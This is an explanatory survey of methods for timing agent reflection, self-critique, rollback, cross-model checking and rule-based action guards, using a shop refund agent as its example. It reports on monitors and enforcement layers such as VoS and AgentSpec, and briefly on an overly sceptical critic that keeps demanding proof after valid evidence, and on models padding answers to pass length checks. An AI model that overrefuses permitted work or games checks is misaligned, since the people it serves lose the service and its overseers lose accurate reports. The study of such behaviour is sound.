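The main problem was the extraction call, which found no evidence to record on 84% of problems, so the triggers had almost nothing to act on. The controller inspected on about 5% of steps, never diversified and never reached "consolidate". The experiment is therefore better evidence about extraction than about the ranking of triggers. Huang suggests that stronger models might fill in the record reliably, but did not test this. The two models used date from 2024, so the idea is worth testing again with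 current ones.

The paper's headline scores of 41% to 56% come from a lighter version with no record, ranked triggers or reflective operations. Ordinary code classifies each problem and sends it to a suitable tool, such as a Python program for mathematics or a tracker that checks whether household actions are possible. This version beat direct answering by 7 to 29 points, which is good evidence for using tools but not for any method of timing reflection.

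### From the "think" tool to PIVOT

An earlier approach let the model decide when to reflect. In March 2025, Anthropic published a "think" tool for complex tasks, which the model could call between other tool calls to write down a thought. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The "think" tool* that the tool itself "does nothing at all". It adds the thought to the log without fetching information or changing any data, so its only effect is to give the model a place to reason partway through a task.

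In an update on 15 December 2025, Anthropic recommended using extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases. Extended thinking is a built-in feature that lets the model reason at length before it answers, and Anthropic describes it as better integrated and better performing.

However, built-in thinking doesn't necessarily happen where a layer needs it. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) found that under default settings, its agents did all their thinking on the first turn, and 99.2% of the steps that wrote the final plan included no thinking. Raising the thinking limit from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens brought no consistent gain. The largest Claude model tested was Opus 4.6, and newer models may spread their thinking differently.

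PIVOT adds four prompts at set points instead:

- Before any tool call, the agent writes a plan that includes dependencies and likely failures.
- After every three rounds of tool calls, it answers three questions: whether the last result was what it expected, which steps remain, and whether the approach needs to change.
- After a failed tool call, it diagnoses the failure and names a different approach. This happens at most three times per task.
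- Before the final answer, it checks the draft against every requirement in the request.

The researchers tested five models on travel planning, shopping and GAIA, a set of general questions that require search and other tools. In one version the agent judged its own work. In the other, the benchmark's grading program supplied a list of the requirements that the agent had failed to meet. These are the scores for Claude Opus 4.6:

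| Test | ReAct | PIVOT, judging itself | PIVOT, with the list of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86.0 | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| Shopping | 50.8 | 55.8 | 98.3 |
| GAIA | 57.0 | 64.8 | 71.5 |

The paper's headline improvement of about 94% matches the rise from 50.8 to 98.3 in shopping. A business has no such list for a live case, and Zhang and colleagues call this version an upper bound. The self-judged version is the relevant one for the refund agent. It beat ReAct in all 15 combinations of model and test, though sometimes by little more than a point.

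In travel planning, removing the final check lowered the self-judged score by 13.3 points on average. Removing the plan lowered it by 11.4 points, and removing the revision after failures lowered it by 10.8. Removing the regular reflection had the smallest effect, 4.2 points, as Huang's checklist might lead one to expect. A partial layer could also be worse than none. Opus 4.6 scored 86.0 with ReAct and no layer, but between 76 and 78 when the layer lacked any one of the plan, the revision or the final check.

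The final check probably matters so much because an agent can retrieve the correct value and still write the wrong one while assembling the plan. This happened in all 27 of the 112 failed travel plans where a rule-based check found a value that contradicted the request or a tool's result. A check just before payment could catch this kind of error in a refund.

Other mistakes are harder to repair so late. The researchers restarted failed runs from successive points to find the last point at which a new attempt could still succeed. Of the 20 cases they could classify, 14 became irrecoverable partway through the run, four were irrecoverable from the first step, and two could still be saved until the last step. The paper's full method therefore looks for the earliest step that the evidence contradicts, keeps the work before it and rewrites the rest. With the same diagnosis, this scored 5.6 points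 higher than making a new plan from scratch.

### Returning to an earlier state

Rewriting a plan doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) restores both the agent's environment and its history, but keeps what the agent learned from the failed attempt.

A reviewer, which is a call to the same model, decides whether the agent should continue or roll back. The agent can request a review when it is stuck, but it can't order a rollback itself. Reviews also take place on a schedule that adapts to how the work is going. At each review, the reviewer rates the urgency of the next one from 0 to 1. By default, the next review comes after 4 steps for a rating of 1, 6 steps for 0.5 and 8 steps for 0.

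If the decision is to go back, another model call locates the failure within a stretch of the run. It then tries to choose the latest saved state in that stretch where the obstacle is absent, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible. The memory kept through the rollback contains the goal, facts about how the environment behaves, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It omits the agent's current situation because a claim such as "the key is in my hand" may be false after the rollback.

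Across three benchmarks, the method had the highest average success rate with each of three models, 3.0 to 6.6 points above the best alternative. The researchers also removed parts of the system on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, using DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | Success rate | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.75% | 0.92 |
| Reflection without rollback | 70.48% | None |
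| Rollback without reflection | 69.37% | 1.30 |
| Reviews only at the agent's request | 73.43% | 0.86 |
| Fixed schedule only | 74.54% | 0.51 |
| Adaptive schedule only | 72.32% | 0.54 |
| Agent's requests plus a fixed schedule | 69.00% | 1.17 |

ReAct scored 67.89%, so reflection or rollback alone added very little, and most of the gain required both. The evidence on timing is less clear. Yu and colleagues credit the adaptive schedule, which did far better than a fixed one when the agent could also ask for reviews, but slightly worse when it could not. More interventions can mean worse results, since the version in the last row reviewed more often than the full system and succeeded less often.

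The paper also proves that the best policy with a free choice of restore points is at least as good as the best policy with a restricted choice. The same holds whenever options are added, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the reviewer chooses well.

The shop can't undo a payment, so the refund agent can roll back only what comes before it, such as a draft, a plan or the assumption register.

### Learning when to intervene

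Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, directly measured the effect of intervening at different points in a run. They took 1,864 runs by two open-weight agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on app-based tasks, household tasks and online shopping. For every step except the last, they replayed the run to that step, inserted one message and let the agent finish. The message came from the agent's own reflection, a critic that could check the environment, a stronger model, or an adviser with notes on typical failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The reflection prompt for the app tasks has the model give each requirement one of the same three statuses that an assumption register uses.

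The researchers also calculated 14 measures of uncertainty from the models' token probabilities. On the app tasks, these helped predict which runs would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But they were little help in choosing where to intervene. Even for the best measure, the median rank correlation between a step's uncertainty and the benefit of a message at that step was only 0.15.

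Interventions also harmed successful runs. On the app tasks, a message at a random step of such a run lowered the score by as much as 0.14 on average for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. If f were 0.14 in the refund example, with the other values unchanged, p would have to exceed 26% before stopping was worthwhile. Qwen lost 9.9 points on these tasks when every run had one intervention.

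Li and colleagues then trained a monitor called VoS (Value of Steering) to predict the benefit of intervening at each step. It acts only when the prediction exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to limit how often VoS disturbs runs that would have succeeded, with a "harm budget" of between 5% and 30% of those runs. VoS beat the unmodified agents in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average, but the gains varied widely. When VoS could examine a finished run and go back, Qwen's score rose from 52.5% to 78.4% on household tasks but only from 65.5% to 66.5% on app tasks.

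VoS leaves the agent's weights alone, but its trigger is still a trained model and needs new data for each agent, type of task and kind of message. None of the other systems requires training:

| System | Trained part | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ReFlect controller | None | A model that can fill in the record reliably |
| PIVOT | None | For the upper-bound version, a grader that knows which requirements failed |
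| Rollback with reflection | None | Surroundings that software can restore |
| VoS | A small monitor that predicts the benefit of intervening | Token probabilities, and many replayed runs with scored results |

A shop that pays to use a closed model may not have access to the token probabilities. It also can't repeat the same refund dozens of times with real customers, so it would need a realistic copy of its systems to collect the training data.

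### Why the chance of error is hard to estimate

The shop knows the size of the refund and can measure the cost of a stop. It can estimate c and f by running old cases with and without the reflection step. But p concerns the refund the agent is about to make, and nobody yet knows whether that refund is wrong.

Past decisions give only an average error rate, which doesn't distinguish a routine refund from a doubtful one. The shop would have to review about 450 past decisions to estimate a rate near 5% to within two percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. Even then, the range would include the break-even point in the example.

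The model's own confidence estimate may not help much. When Li and colleagues asked Gemma how confident it was, it gave the maximum score at 86% of its steps. Trained predictors can also look better than they are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites one with an AUROC of 0.941 on telecom support tasks, but it used complete runs, so its predictions came too late to stop a run. Because a predictor can score well simply by recognising hard tasks, the paper also examines how much accuracy remains when the predictor compares successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model.

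Knowing that a task is hard gives some information about p. But if the agent fails because the task is beyond its ability, having the same model look again is unlikely to help, so c may be lowest where p is highest. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, makes the related point that whether stopping, switching models or retrying can help depends on the cause of the failure.

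Even a perfect estimate of p would not fully solve the problem. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) calculates that perfect prediction would raise success by at most 4 to 8 points, because correcting a run midway has its own drawbacks. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, show that an intervention can help in one situation but not in another with the same risk of failure. On household tasks, they trained one predictor on failures and another on the measured benefit of intervening, with everything else the same. Regret, the average shortfall from the best available choice, was 0.51 with the first predictor and 0.09 with the second. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

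The shop is therefore better off testing a trigger by how the stop changes decisions than by how well the trigger predicts errors. The shop can replay past refunds in a copy of its systems, with and without the stop, and count how many decisions get better and how many get worse. The test has to include refunds that the agent originally got right, since those are the only ones a stop can make worse.

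## Having the model criticise and revise its own work

Once the layer has stopped the agent, the simplest reflection step is to ask the model to find faults in its own work and improve it. Reflect, a method by Bell and colleagues, does this with a written list of principles, which they call a constitution.

### How Reflect works

Reflect uses one model throughout and calls it two or three times:

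1. The model answers the user with all the principles in its prompt.
2. The model rates its answer on each principle, from 1 (completely fails to conform) to 5 (completely conforms).
3. If any rating falls below a threshold, the model writes a critique based on the low-scoring principles and then a revised answer. Otherwise the user gets the first answer.

With ratings s₁ to sₙ and a threshold τ, the model revises when min(s₁, …, sₙ) < τ. Bell and colleagues set τ at 3, so a single rating of 1 or 2 triggers a revision however high the others are. If the ratings were averaged, a high score for politeness could offset a low score for a serious violation.

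The third step is a single call in which the model must write the critique before the revision. It generates text in order, so the critique can influence only what comes after it.

Suppose the refund agent drafts this reply: "I'm sorry that your product is defective. I have approved your refund of 480 dollars." With four invented principles, the ratings might look like this (the reasons are for the reader, since Reflect's rating prompt requests only numbers):

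| Principle | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State as fact only what the shop has confirmed | 1 | The draft treats the defect as established |
| Ask for missing evidence before deciding | 1 | The draft doesn't request a photo |
| Name the rule behind the decision | 2 | The draft mentions neither rule |
| Be polite and brief | 5 | The draft is both |

The lowest rating is 1, so the model has to revise. In its critique, it might point out that the shop has no evidence of the defect beyond the customer's claim. The new reply could then read: "Your order is 35 days old, and our usual limit is 30 days. A different rule may apply if the product is defective, so please send us a photo of the fault." The shop has to run this step before the agent calls the payment tool.

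Reflect can repeat the rating and revision, but the published experiments used one cycle, so the model returned the revised answer without a second rating. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a revision can introduce new violations.

The ratings can also be too high. In one published example, a parent asks how to motivate a child to do chores. The model gave its answer a 3 on three principles, although it wrote beside those ratings that the answer had not followed them. A 3 meets the threshold, so none of the three was flagged for revision. The only principle rated below 3 required a reference to major events in US history, and the revised advice mentioned the Great Depression.

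### Violation rates before and after

Bell and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. They drew 500 prompts from each of two datasets that researchers use to provoke bad answers. They paired the single questions from SafeRLHF with 12 principles and the longer conversations from HH-RLHF with 10. GPT-4.1 rated every answer, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. GPT-4.1 agreed with human raters about as often as the human raters agreed with each other.

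| Dataset | Model | Violations before revision | Violations with Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, 12 principles | GPT-4.1-Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| | Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF, 10 principles | GPT-4.1-Mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

These rates are averages across the principles, so the share of answers that still violate at least one principle may be much higher than 3.5%. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the average number of violations per answer across the 12 principles fell from about 0.93 to 0.41.

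The model already had the principles in its prompt when it wrote the "before" answers, so the table shows what rating and revision added to a good prompt. On the same 12, GPT-4.1-Mini averaged 1.68 out of 5 without the principles, 4.55 with them in the prompt, and 4.65 with Reflect as well. Most of the average improvement came from the prompt, and Reflect mainly reduced the remaining failures.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may need less correction. Within the GPT-4.1 family, Reflect raised the average score by 0.51 for the smallest model, 0.10 for the middle one and 0.07 for the largest. The smallest model with Reflect scored slightly higher than the middle one without it (4.61 against 4.55).

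Bell and colleagues also deliberately chose unusual principles that the models' training had not emphasised, such as using gentle humour or considering the consequences for seven generations. Their scores measure how well an answer conforms to these principles, not how useful it is. In another published example, Claude Haiku 3.5 revised its advice on taking lecture notes to include local resources. The new version named the same methods but replaced most of the instructions for using them with suggestions to visit campus offices. The researchers also suspect that GPT-4.1 favours answers that mention each principle explicitly.

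Reflect did little damage to factual answers. GPT-4.1-Mini scored 94.7% on school mathematics without any principles and 95.1% with Reflect. On a sample from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, its score fell from 87.6% to 85.8%. It fell by the same amount when the prompt included the principles but the model didn't revise its answers, so the revision step doesn't explain the drop.

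### The cost in tokens

Bell and colleagues compared Reflect with an older method of repeated critique and revision, Self-Refine, which they adapted to use the same principles. The adapted version writes a full critique before scoring the answer, and its prompts include several worked examples. The researchers ran both methods on GPT-4.1-Mini, first with the 12 unusual principles and then with three that the model already followed well: honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

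| Method | Tokens, 12 principles | Violations | Tokens, 3 familiar principles | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the prompt only | 742 | 7.7% | 159 | 0.27% |
| Reflect | 3,717 (5.0×) | 3.5% | 591 (3.7×) | 0.20% |
| Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 (9.8×) | 1.8% | 4,502 (28.2×) | 0.60% |
| Self-Refine, all cycles | 20,744 (28.0×) | 1.4% | 9,267 (58.2×) | 0.53% |

On the 12 principles, a single cycle of Self-Refine left only about half as many violations as Reflect, although the paper describes the two methods' violation rates as comparable. Reflect used fewer extra tokens for each violation removed, roughly 5,800 compared with 9,300 for Self-Refine. A shop might still choose Self-Refine if each violation could cost it hundreds of dollars.

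On the familiar principles, one cycle of Self-Refine raised the violation rate from 0.27% to 0.60%. If this test also used 500 prompts, that is an increase from 4 violations to 9 among 1,500 ratings, which could be due to chance. Self-Refine used 28 times as many tokens with no visible benefit. Reflect used fewer tokens because it skips the revision when the ratings are good, but it makes the rating call every time.

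### The dispute over self-correction

Reflect has the model compare an answer with a list. Finding a mistake in its own reasoning is a different task, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether models can do it. Intrinsic self-correction is their term for revision without new evidence from a tool, a person or another model.

Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they revised it without outside feedback. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues argued that the literature had overstated the benefits of self-correction because of impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues summarise this criticism and add that some reported gains depended on known correct answers.

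Tyen and colleagues (2024) separated the ability to find a mistake from the ability to correct it. A model may be unable to find a mistake but able to correct it once someone has located it. This could explain why the same model does well with feedback and badly without it.

Those papers predate most reasoning models, which vendors train to work through a problem at length before answering. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including many reasoning models, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and an answer counted as successful only if it met every item. Over five rounds without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 8.1% to 7.9%.

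The researchers then showed Gemini the whole checklist without telling it which items it had failed, and its score reached 75.8%. When they gave models only half the checklist, the models fixed those items but still struggled with the rest. Finding the fault therefore seems harder than fixing it, as Tyen and colleagues had argued. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers built most checklists from reference answers, so an item may give away part of the solution.

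In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how many answers revision corrected and how many it made wrong, testing 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal inference. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, but some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points in mathematics, even though it abandoned 19.1% of the answers it had originally got right.

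Strong models have less to gain and more to lose. If A is the share of answers that were right at first, and c and f are again the chances that reflection corrects a wrong answer and spoils a right one, then:

**change in accuracy = (1 − A)·c − A·f**

On the reading test, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. About 89% of its answers were right to begin with, so it spoiled more answers (159) than it corrected (122), and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, corrected 27 mathematics answers and spoiled 31, though many of its reasoning traces had reached their length limit. Zhang could check the paired records behind only two of the mathematics results, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

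The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to revise the same reading answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and instructions that pushed harder for a change spoiled more answers than they fixed. The critic's instructions should therefore make it easy to leave a good draft unchanged.

Other recent results are more favourable. Stav and colleagues tested five models on SAT puzzles, which ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies every condition in a list. Solving such a puzzle can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution is easy. Revision removed about 66% of the models' errors on average, and at most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong.

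The same models did less well where answers were harder to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on the SAT puzzles, but on a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems it changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives clues to a partner, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. These comparisons used a single first answer as the baseline, so they don't show whether revision was the best use of the extra computation.

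Smaller models can benefit too. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit critique before the revision raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 55.6% to 58.0%. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that a structured form of self-correction improved results for GPT-4o and other models from the same period, with little improvement after two or three rounds. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without special reasoning training could recover from errors planted in their work.

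Reasoning models already do a lot of self-correction partway through an answer, which is different from reviewing a finished one. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of their responses, compared with 3% to 15% for similar models without reasoning training. A critique afterwards may therefore repeat work the model has already done. The early claim that models can't correct their reasoning was too broad, but the newer evidence doesn't support adding a revision to every answer.

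### Why a violation may be easier to spot than a wrong conclusion

Reflect's results are compatible with the failures on reasoning tasks because the critic checks different things in each. The model is given both the draft and the principle, so if the principle is "ask for missing evidence before deciding", it only has to look for such a request in the draft. But checking whether a conclusion is true may require it to solve the problem again with the same knowledge that produced the mistake.

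A critic also has the whole answer to read and can consider the principles one by one. A model writing the opening of a reply has to plan for every principle at once, because the rest doesn't exist yet. Bell and colleagues argue that this difference makes models better at noticing violations than at avoiding them.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar divide among reasoning tasks. Checking was most useful for logic puzzles and mathematics, where a solution can often be tested step by step. It was less useful for factual questions, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise a wrong answer about it.

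Some principles also require outside facts. "Don't describe a defect as confirmed without proof" concerns the agent's reply and its records, but "refund only defective products" depends on the product. The refund agent can't learn whether the screen is cracked by rereading. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use feedback in words, makes the general point that internal feedback can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

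A critic can also apply a sensible principle too strictly. *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, 2025) had six models write an answer and then evaluate it as a legal, ethical or psychological expert. The added scepticism improved truthfulness by 6.12% but reduced scores on a bias-detection test by 6.10%, because the models gave up conclusions that the context supported. In the shop, a critic like this might keep demanding proof after the customer has sent a good photo.

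### Choosing the critic

When a model criticises its own work, the shop needs no second contract and doesn't have to send its customers' data to another company. The main drawback is that the model may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Li-Chen and colleagues also describe a "self-correction blind spot", in which models miss errors in their own output but catch identical ones in text from another source.

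Lu and colleagues measured this problem with 37 open-weight models on nine sets of tasks. One model answered, another judged the answer right or wrong, and the researchers calculated how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept trying until the judge accepted an answer:

**verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right**

Suppose 80% of the agent's refund decisions are right, and 88% of those the critic accepts are right, a gain of eight percentage points. A critic that accepted every decision would be correct 80% of the time and add nothing, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to a critic's value.

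Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in another model family. Judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. In the two Qwen families studied, reasoning training made models better at judging other families' work but more likely to approve their own mistakes. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging themselves, perhaps because they already checked their work in 96% and 73% of their answers, respectively.

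The self-ratings in Reflect erred the other way, tending to report violations where GPT-4.1 found none. A model can be too strict when checking its work against a list of principles and too lenient when checking its own reasoning, so the shop should test its critic separately on each kind of check. A critic from another vendor is most worth paying for when the decision depends on reasoning.

A more elaborate option is debate, in which several models answer, read one another's answers and revise. Debate usually beats a single answer, but it uses much more computation. It is fairer to compare debate with independent voting, where the system uses the same amount of computation to generate separate answers and takes the most common one.

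*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tasks. The advantage disappeared when debate was compared with voting among nine independent answers, and voting won by 2.3 points on a test of common sense.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, explain how reading can crowd out thinking. They consider agents that each have a fixed number of tokens for both. If each of n agents reads one message of m tokens from every other agent, then:

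**tokens left for thinking = total − question − overhead − (n − 1)·m**

Suppose an agent has 4,000 tokens in total, and the question takes 500, overhead takes 100 and each message it reads takes 400. An agent working alone has 3,400 tokens left for thinking, while an agent in a group of five that reads one message from each of the others has 1,800. Self-critique also leaves fewer tokens for thinking, since a model that rereads one 400-token draft of its own has 3,000 left.

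Across 980 settings with five open-weight models, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The difference nearly disappeared when the agents had plenty of tokens. Earlier work cited in the study found that debate did better when each agent had its own token budget, so the study's result applies mainly to tight, shared budgets.

Voting helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two voters' errors, n voters are equivalent to only n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent ones. Nine voters are equivalent to five independent ones at ρ = 0.1, but only 1.8 at ρ = 0.5, where even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than two. If most voters are likely to choose the same wrong answer, adding more makes that answer more likely to win.

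Using different models together can reduce this overlap. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. This is good evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't show that the models had to talk to each other to benefit from it.

Sometimes a longer attempt by one model is enough. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared a single answer with three alternatives on a difficult multiple-choice test. One was a longer attempt, with instructions to work carefully and verify the result. The others were three rounds of revision in isolation and three rounds of debate between copies of the same model:

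| Model | Single answer | Longer attempt | Isolated revision | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3% (253 tokens) | 66.7% (619) | 66.7% (6,170) | 60.7% (17,401) |
| Ministral | 53.7% (786) | 70.0% (1,536) | 65.3% (12,831) | 62.0% (28,631) |
| Llama | 46.0% (290) | 46.7% (1,408) | 47.7% (7,009) | 45.0% (18,723) |

Debate used the most compute for all three models and never performed best. The longer attempt did not always help. On a hard mathematics test, it lowered Ministral's score from 24.7% to 18.7%, while isolated revision raised it to 48.3%. Debate may still suit some tasks, because the models were small and *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead of voting on average.

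A debate would do little to help the refund agent, because every participant would read the same unproven claim. The agent's own model can check the wording of its reply against the shop's principles. When a customer sends a photo, a model from another vendor can separately judge whether it shows a defect, ideally before seeing the first model's answer. If the two models disagree, a person should look at the photo.

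## Checking with programs and stopping failed actions

A checker is an ordinary program that tests an output against stated requirements without calling the model. It can look up whether an order record contains a photo, but deciding whether the photo shows a broken screen takes judgement. A checker takes very little compute to run and always returns the same result for the same input.

### What a program can test

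A program can test a requirement if someone can write down a procedure that ends in yes or no and uses only text or records the program can read. Many requirements have one part that meets this standard and another that doesn't:

| Requirement | What a program can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reply under 80 words | The number of words | Whether the reply leaves out something the customer needs |
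| Name the rule behind the decision | Whether the words "30 days" appear | Whether the reply explains the rule correctly |
| Refund no more than the customer paid | Two amounts | Nothing, if the records are right |
| Get proof of the defect | Whether the record contains a photo | Whether the photo shows a defect |
| Refund only at the customer's request | Little | Whether the customer wanted a refund or was only asking about one |

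A program needs conventions even to check counts. In *Logical AI OS*, Yuan excludes punctuation from the length, accepts anything from 160 to 240 when a user asks for "about 200 characters", and passes an answer with seven points when the user asked for five. Someone else might reasonably choose differently on all three. Requirements about structure are harder to check because the program has to recognise a list or a title before it can test it, and the first version of Yuan's checker often failed to recognise them.

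### Repairing an answer

*Logical AI OS* reads the user's requests, controls the answer's length while the model writes, checks the result and repairs any failures.

Yuan tested three ways of repairing an answer that fails:

- **Whole-answer retry** tells the model which requests it missed and what the targets were, and has it rewrite the answer once.
- **Local patch** changes only the failing part. If the layer can't locate that part, the model rewrites everything.
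- **Conservative** repair tries mechanical fixes and then a local patch. It delivers the result only if every request is then met, and otherwise returns the original answer.

Suppose the refund agent writes a 140-word reply and the limit is 80 words. A whole-answer retry produces a new reply, while a local patch might shorten one long paragraph. If the patched reply is still 90 words long, the agent sends the 140-word original under the conservative strategy.

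The main test used 329 Chinese prompts and four small models, three from the Qwen family and a reasoning model built on a Qwen base. The table counts the answers that met every request the layer had read, with whole-answer retry as the repair:

| Model | Bare model | With the layer | Extra generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 167 | 259 | 66% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 209 | 284 | 54% |
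| Qwen, 14 billion | 215 | 281 | 53% |
| Reasoning model, 7 billion | 170 | 238 | 43% |

These are large gains, and no answer that passed without the layer failed with it. The layer also did better than a generic request to try again, which brought no significant gain. The counts with the layer come from a rerun after Yuan corrected its length control, which had counted punctuation although the revised checker did not. Before that correction, the counts with the same checker were 233, 263, 268 and 217. Yuan measured the times before the correction and did not repeat the measurements.

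The counts also depend on which requests the layer detects, and it misses some. It found nothing to check in 25 of the prompts, and the answers to those prompts count as passes in both columns.

### What the repairs damaged

Two AI models, Claude and GPT, judged whether answers were still usable after repair. Each sample contained 60 answers that had triggered a repair:

| Model and judge | Usable before repair | Made unusable by whole-answer retry | By local patch | By conservative repair |
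|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, Claude | 42 | 52% | 45% | 21% |
| 3 billion, GPT | 23 | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| 14 billion, Claude | 49 | 67% | 53% | 24% |
| 14 billion, GPT | 32 | 63% | 41% | 28% |

The percentages are shares of the answers that were originally usable. The strategies rarely made unusable answers usable, and none did so for more than three answers in a sample. The two judges agreed only moderately, and Claude had helped with the research, but both judges found that whole-answer retry did the most damage and conservative repair the least. The figures exclude answers that passed the first check, which the layer leaves unchanged.

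An answer can meet its specification and still be worse, because the checker measures only part of what makes it good. Rewriting the whole answer to fix one failed item can damage the rest. If the refund agent cuts its reply from 140 words to 80 by dropping the request for a photo, the reply passes the word count check, but the customer no longer knows what to do. A model can also reach a minimum length by padding. On 72 prompts that requested a length, whole-answer retry met it in 62 by the ordinary count, but in only 55 after Yuan removed repeated sentences and pleasantries.

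The judges also saw the original and repaired answers to 90 prompts side by side and selected every acceptable one. Claude accepted at least one repaired answer but not the original for 49 prompts, and only the original for 7. For GPT, the counts were 18 and 12, a difference that could be chance. However, the layer had up to three attempts per prompt and the bare model had one, whereas a real system delivers a single answer. Claude favored whole-answer retry alone over the original by 30 prompts to 26, while GPT favored the original by 22 to 16.

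Yuan then discounted selections that fell short of the required length. Under this rule, every strategy came out ahead with both judges, but only one of the six comparisons was significant. The rule also favours a layer whose purpose is to fix length.

The layer is clearly good at making answers meet explicit requests, but there is little evidence that users would prefer its answers. A shop should try mechanical fixes first, such as removing a forbidden word, and keep the original answer until something other than the checker has compared the two versions. The models tested were small, and a current model may do less damage when it rewrites an answer.

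### A rule for an action

Checking an action is in one respect simpler than checking a reply, because a tool call has named fields. The layer can read the amount of a refund directly from its field, without having to find it in the text.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that makes the layer run a check), a condition and a consequence. In the paper's example, an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient isn't a family member, the user has to confirm the transfer first.

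There are four possible consequences:

- **Stop** ends the agent's task.
- **User inspection** pauses the agent until a person allows the action or stops it.
- **Self-examination** tells the model which rule it has broken and has it plan a different action.
- **A predefined action** runs something that the rule's author chose in advance, such as slowing a car down.

The refund needs at least two rules. In AgentSpec's notation, where an exclamation mark means "not", they could look like this:

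```
rule @late_refund_without_proof
trigger issue_refund
check
    !confirmed_within_30_days
    !defect_confirmed
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end

rule @late_refund_with_proof
trigger issue_refund
check
    !confirmed_within_30_days
    defect_confirmed
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

A rule takes effect only when all its conditions are true, so alternatives need separate rules. The first rule covers a customer who claims a defect without proof, and it sends the agent back to plan another step, such as asking for a photo. The second covers a confirmed defect on a late order, where the shop's two policies conflict. The inspection should go to a manager rather than the customer, who could approve their own refund.

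The first condition is "not confirmed within 30 days" rather than "older than 30 days" so that a missing order date also stops the payment.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on simulated household robots and self-driving cars, and on software that runs code. With the rules in force, the robots carried out none of the hazardous tasks. Without the rules, they had completed up to 79% of these tasks in some hazard categories. The share of safe tasks they completed also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%. The cars complied with traffic law in all eight scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, while the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds.

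The researchers wrote the rules from the test sets' own descriptions of the risks, so these results show how well rules deal with hazards that someone has anticipated. Rules can also flag harmless actions. Across the 25 categories of risky code, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of these harmless and let them run. If the consequence had been "stop" instead of "user inspection", the rules would have blocked those 58 programs too.

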